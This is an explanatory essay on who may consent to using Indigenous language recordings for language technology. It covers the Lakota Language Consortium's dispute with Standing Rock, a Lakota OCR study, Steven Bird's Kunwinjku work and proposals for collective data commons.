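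Every interviewee said that a project "must start with a community need", and that outsiders recognise such needs only through long relationships. Many warned against arriving with a solution and preferred to demonstrate existing tools and let people try them on their own languages. Several wanted better ways to search old recordings. Others would start with Aboriginal English, Australian Kriol and Torres Strait Creole, because many communities use these languages in schools, clinics and paid work. Some advised storing a project's data in a lasting archive format, since "apps and websites are disposable".

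Cooper and colleagues recommend working with bodies that represent the community as well as with individual friends. A representative body can bargain with a university on more equal terms than one speaker can, and it already has its members' trust. Researchers should negotiate control of the project's resources at the start and recognise Indigenous ownership or co-ownership of the data.

Their advice does not cover what happens when such a body refuses, or who may publish a finished model. It comes mostly from non-Indigenous researchers, and none of the interviewees came from a Torres Strait Islander community. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their insight into what the communities think. The interviews are good evidence of how experienced outsiders try to avoid trouble, but weaker evidence of whether the communities were satisfied.

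### The Lakota recordings

About 2,000 people speak Lakota, mainly in North and South Dakota, and most of them are elders. In 2005 Jan Ullrich, who founded the non-profit Lakota Language Consortium with Wilhelm Meya, began working with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent speaker from the Standing Rock Reservation. She and other elders helped him compile a dictionary. The consortium also produced textbooks, picture books, a dictionary app and a phone keyboard. The tribe at first saw this work as a way to revive the language, according to *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024).

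The partnership broke down after Delores Taken Alive's death in 2020. Her grandson Ray, a Lakota teacher, wanted to hear every recording of her. The tribal radio station gave him its recordings, but by his account Ullrich told him that the consortium could not share its own without a grant. Ray Taken Alive then made his own materials with local elders and posted daily lessons on Facebook that drew on what his grandmother had taught him. Soon afterwards he received a notice accusing him of copyright infringement.

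The consortium has repeatedly said that it has not copyrighted the language itself, but it registered the recordings, dictionary and teaching materials under its own name alone. *Speaking Authorship*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, explains that members of the tribe therefore need the consortium's permission to use these materials, and may have to pay, even for recordings of their own relatives.

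In May 2022 the tribal council voted unanimously to banish the consortium, Meya and Ullrich from the reservation. Brewer (2022), in *Lakota elders helped a white man preserve their language*, called this a "rare and severe step". The council's resolution also requires future language projects run by outsiders to pay speakers fairly. A local report, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council banishes Lakota Language Consortium*, described a growing list of tribes cutting ties with the consortium.

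In March 2023 the consortium's leaders filed an ethics complaint with South Dakota's education authorities against Ray Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal. They accused the couple of a "malicious campaign" of defamation. The couple could have lost their teaching licences. Nine tribes, including Standing Rock, wrote letters supporting the couple. The Oglala Sioux Tribe, which had earlier backed the consortium, did not write one. Three schools on its Pine Ridge Reservation were working with the consortium. The authorities ruled for the couple in June 2023.

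On 10 October 2024 the Standing Rock council resolved to sue for the recordings of its citizens and everything made from them. It then sued in its own tribal court, alleging that the consortium had broken its consultant agreements and the tribe's Cultural Resource Code of 2015.

The consortium's side appears in mctlaw's *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*, a notice from the law firm that represents it. The consortium has asked the court to dismiss the case on three grounds:

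- The contract claims are too old, because the tribe's own law sets a six-year limit.
- The Code cannot apply to events from before it existed.
- The tribe reads the Code as giving it automatic ownership of every recording, story or language project that a member creates on the reservation, which goes too far.

The consortium says that the speakers took part voluntarily, were paid or offered payment, and permitted educational use of the recordings. It believes individual members should decide what happens to their own work. Its lawyer suggests that the Code protects only intellectual property the tribe already owns. Schafer also found a pledge on the consortium's website to move its language data into community archives at Standing Rock and Pine Ridge, where the tribes would own them permanently. By then Ullrich was the only non-Native member of its board.

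The tribal court does not appear to have published a ruling. So far the tribe has kept the consortium off its land, and Ray Taken Alive has kept his job. There is no public sign that the tribe has obtained the recordings or the copyrights. Anyone on the reservation can still download the dictionary app despite the banishment.

Each side's position has an awkward consequence. If the tribe owns everything its members create on the reservation, it also owns Ray Taken Alive's lessons, and a future council could stop them, as the consortium tried to. If individual speakers decide alone, a few elders can sign away much of a people's recorded speech, and their grandchildren will have to ask an outsider for access. The tribe's position is easier to defend for a collection of many people's recordings than for one teacher's lessons.

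Although the dispute is not about AI, a developer would want these same materials to train a Lakota translator or synthetic voice. Permission given in 2005 for educational use can hardly have covered either. An agreement made today could give each speaker a say over the use of their own voice, give the family a copy of the recordings, and require the tribe's consent for any use the speaker had not discussed.

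The consortium also promoted a spelling system, the Standard Lakota Orthography. More than ten spelling systems exist for Lakota, and many speakers object to anyone setting a standard for such a varied language, particularly an outside organisation that sought copyrights. Standing Rock expelled the consortium but still uses its system because it is regular and easier to teach. People there call it the "suggested" orthography.

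### Public-domain pages that researchers kept private

That account of the spelling comes from *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (Wright, Ma and colleagues, October 2026), a study of software that turns scanned Lakota pages into text. The researchers scanned 1,137 pages and transcribed 44 representative ones by hand. Thirty of those 44 pages were by Ella Deloria, a Lakota linguist who typed up traditional stories in the 1930s and had the accent marks added by hand.

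An existing small model got 17.1 per cent of characters wrong. After fine-tuning on about 35 transcribed pages, the best system got 3.9 per cent wrong, and nine pages were enough to reach about 5 per cent. These figures are for pages on which a person had marked each line of text. When a program marked the lines, the error rate rose to about 7 per cent. The models can run on an ordinary computer, so an archive does not have to send its pages to a company.

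The documents are in the public domain, and the researchers could legally have published them. Instead they withhold the scans and full transcriptions, apart from brief examples, and do not link to the sources. They explain that some tribal members do not want such materials available to the public. The wider archive is for internal tribal access only.

Withholding the transcriptions gives useful protection, because a developer can train a translator much more easily on clean text than on a faded scan. But another team that found the same pages could transcribe 35 of them and build its own reader, much as another team could rebuild IBM's contaminated translator.

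Wright and colleagues also let discussions with Lakota teachers and revitalisation workers guide what they built. The team worked on transcription because it was slowing down the digitising of old documents. They did not automate translation, because translating the texts by hand gave learners useful practice.

The researchers credit "tribal members" and "community partners", and thank two people from Standing Rock's language programme, but they do not name a council or other body that decided to restrict the pages. This omission matters less for a restriction than it would for a publication, because a tribal body can open the archive later. But the restriction may also cut off people of Lakota descent who are not members of a tribe from their great-grandparents' stories.

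### When speakers disagree

Steven Bird, a computer scientist and linguist in northern Australia, favours community control, but his work can also support critics of a community veto. He writes in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020) that "no community speaks with a single voice". An outsider who thinks he is working with the community may have sided with one clan, or with a gatekeeper who controls access to everyone else.

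A leader's refusal also binds people who disagree with it. A patient who wants to understand a Spanish-speaking doctor may have had no say in a council's decision to block a translation tool, and may not share its worries about sacred songs. Leaders might also refuse for reasons of their own, such as keeping control of information.

Speakers who live away from their territory may need a language tool more than those at home, because they have fewer neighbours to talk to in the language, yet councils and assemblies usually meet on the territory. Most members of Te Hiku's five tribes, for example, live outside the Far North.

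Many languages also belong to more than one people. Standing Rock and the Oglala Sioux both speak Lakota but took different views of the consortium. Quechua and Aymara are each spoken in several countries, so no single government could consent for all their speakers. If every people can veto a release, the most cautious one decides for the rest, and if none can, the most permissive one does.

These difficulties are real, but they do not entitle the developer to decide. Publishing a model while speakers are split permanently takes one side, so it is better to wait, since the team can still publish later. Waiting has drawbacks when most speakers are elderly. That is a good reason to make recordings now, and perhaps to offer a hosted tool, both of which can be done without publishing a model.

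A council's veto can also be narrower than critics fear. It can cover pooled recordings and the release of a model without covering what any speaker teaches or posts online. The council could keep the model's weights private and still let the hospital patient use a hosted translator at medical appointments. If the council refuses even that, the patient has a real grievance, and a way for members to challenge the decision would help more than a company that ignores the council.

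Speakers who live away from their community are now easier to include. The students who named the Nheengatu writing app opened their vote to the whole community, and a tribe could run a similar vote online for members in distant cities.

The objection about shared languages is the hardest to answer. Each Lakota tribe can decide about its own elders' recordings, which suits archives and synthetic voices. But a translation tool trained only on Pine Ridge material would also work on much of what people write at Standing Rock, so it would affect people there too.

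### Starting from what people want

Bird's answer is that developers should start by learning what a community is trying to do. They usually arrive with a standard list of tools, such as a speech recogniser and a translator, and ask for the data to build them. If they learn first that people don't want a tool, nobody has to work out who may refuse it.

Bird includes himself among those who treated endangered languages as a chance to collect data and build technology. He writes that after 25 years there is little evidence that documenting languages has done much to save them. He quotes Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man who told a government meeting on digital solutions that "you don't revive a language with an app". Clayton-Dixon wanted people to reconnect with one another and with their land.

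In Australian Aboriginal communities, Bird's method often begins with a conversation over tea by a fire, with no interview questions. Developers then look at what people are already motivated to do and ask whether technology could support it. This also makes the question of authority easier, because developers who help an existing school or ranger programme can usually find out who runs it.

Bird had learned much of this in Arnhem Land, in the far north of Australia, where about 2,000 people speak Kunwinjku. He arrived in 2016, hoping to collect a million words of transcribed speech and build the usual tools. Bird and Yibarbuk (2024) report in *Centering the Speech Community* that people failed to turn up for recording sessions or politely drifted away. Dean Yibarbuk, a senior elder who chaired the boards of a local school and a land management organisation, then invited him to work with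 both.

Over three years they ran six two-week workshops on language and technology. Some participants tried transcribing but soon tired of it, though they enjoyed discussing words and their cultural meaning. Nobody expressed a need for machine translation, and people already used Aboriginal English with outsiders. They wanted to pass on knowledge to children, young rangers and newcomers, and they kept recruiting Bird to help.

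The tools that came out of this were very simple:

- Bird took a selfie with each new acquaintance and recorded the kinship terms the two of them should use for each other. He had first designed an app around portraits, but photographing a stranger felt too uncomfortable.
- While working alongside people, he made recordings of 10 to 15 seconds in which a speaker corrected his attempt at a phrase. He collected hundreds and used them to practise.
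- He recorded local people showing him round the settlement, then listened again while walking the same route.

All three helped a person learn the language, whereas most language technology relies on people to train a model. Bird had not trained a model on the recordings, so he did not have to ask anyone to approve a release.

The evidence comes from one project in one place, described by the newcomer and the elder who invited him. Yibarbuk could fairly be called a gatekeeper, but he held recognised positions, and the traditional custodians, the land management board, the Northern Land Council and a university ethics committee also approved the research. Bird and Yibarbuk say that nobody can copy their route, but that developers anywhere can put the speech community first.

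Bird's advice to start from what people want could lead to a different tool elsewhere. Most participants in Mager and colleagues' survey wanted a translator, so a developer who followed the advice in their communities might build one. The advice also works only if developers are willing to visit. A company can build a Kunwinjku translator from text it collects on the web without ever learning that the community didn't ask for one.

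### Bodies that could decide together

Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a Mixe linguist and activist from Oaxaca in southern Mexico, wants communities to make technology together. Her model is *tequio*, the unpaid work that community members do for the common benefit, such as repairing a road. Mager and colleagues cite her 2020 essay *A modest proposal to save the world* and her phrase "technological creation and innovation as a common good". They connect her proposal to self-determination, which they say includes control over the data and knowledge a community creates.

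On this view the right to decide is collective. An elder would not acquire it by making a recording, nor a developer by training a model. Tequio also suggests that the people who share the work of recording, correcting and teaching should have a voice. That would suit a village with an assembly, but it would be harder to apply to a language spoken across hundreds of villages. A strict version would also exclude people who are too old or too far away to contribute.

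A data commons is an attempt to organise collective decisions on a larger scale. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* (2026) defines it as a shared framework that lets communities decide together how others manage, access and use their data, and that returns benefits to them. The GovLab, a research group in New York, is promoting the idea with UNESCO and Microsoft. On 22 September 2026 the three held a meeting in New York with Indigenous leaders, researchers, foundations and companies.

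UNESCO published the meeting's non-binding conclusions on 21 October. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), participants called for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design, not merely to be included. AIthropology Lab also points out that a technology company helped convene this discussion about terms that communities should set.

The practical part is a six-month programme of training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led teams. Applications closed on 14 August 2026, and Indigenous experts were to choose the teams. The application form, Open Data Policy Lab's *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, states that the partners will not collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities. Teams will finish with proposals to show to possible funders. The GovLab says the programme does not aim to create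 data commons directly.

The programme does not settle who may speak for a language. Applicants must demonstrate "institutional or community support", so a university's backing might be enough without a language authority's approval. A commons would have to decide who its members are and how they vote. For Lakota, Standing Rock and the Oglala Sioux would both need seats, and would have to agree whether either could block the other. One workable rule would require every member to agree before anyone published a model's weights, but only a majority to approve a hosted service that the members could later close.

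Agreements described in similar language can leave communities with very different amounts of control. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* set out a joint commitment to gather language data with consent and make non-proprietary data "open to every builder". Under that commitment, speakers decide whether to contribute, and any developer may then use the data. In a data commons, the community would still decide on each new use. A council offered both arrangements should ask whether it could refuse later developers after handing over its recordings.
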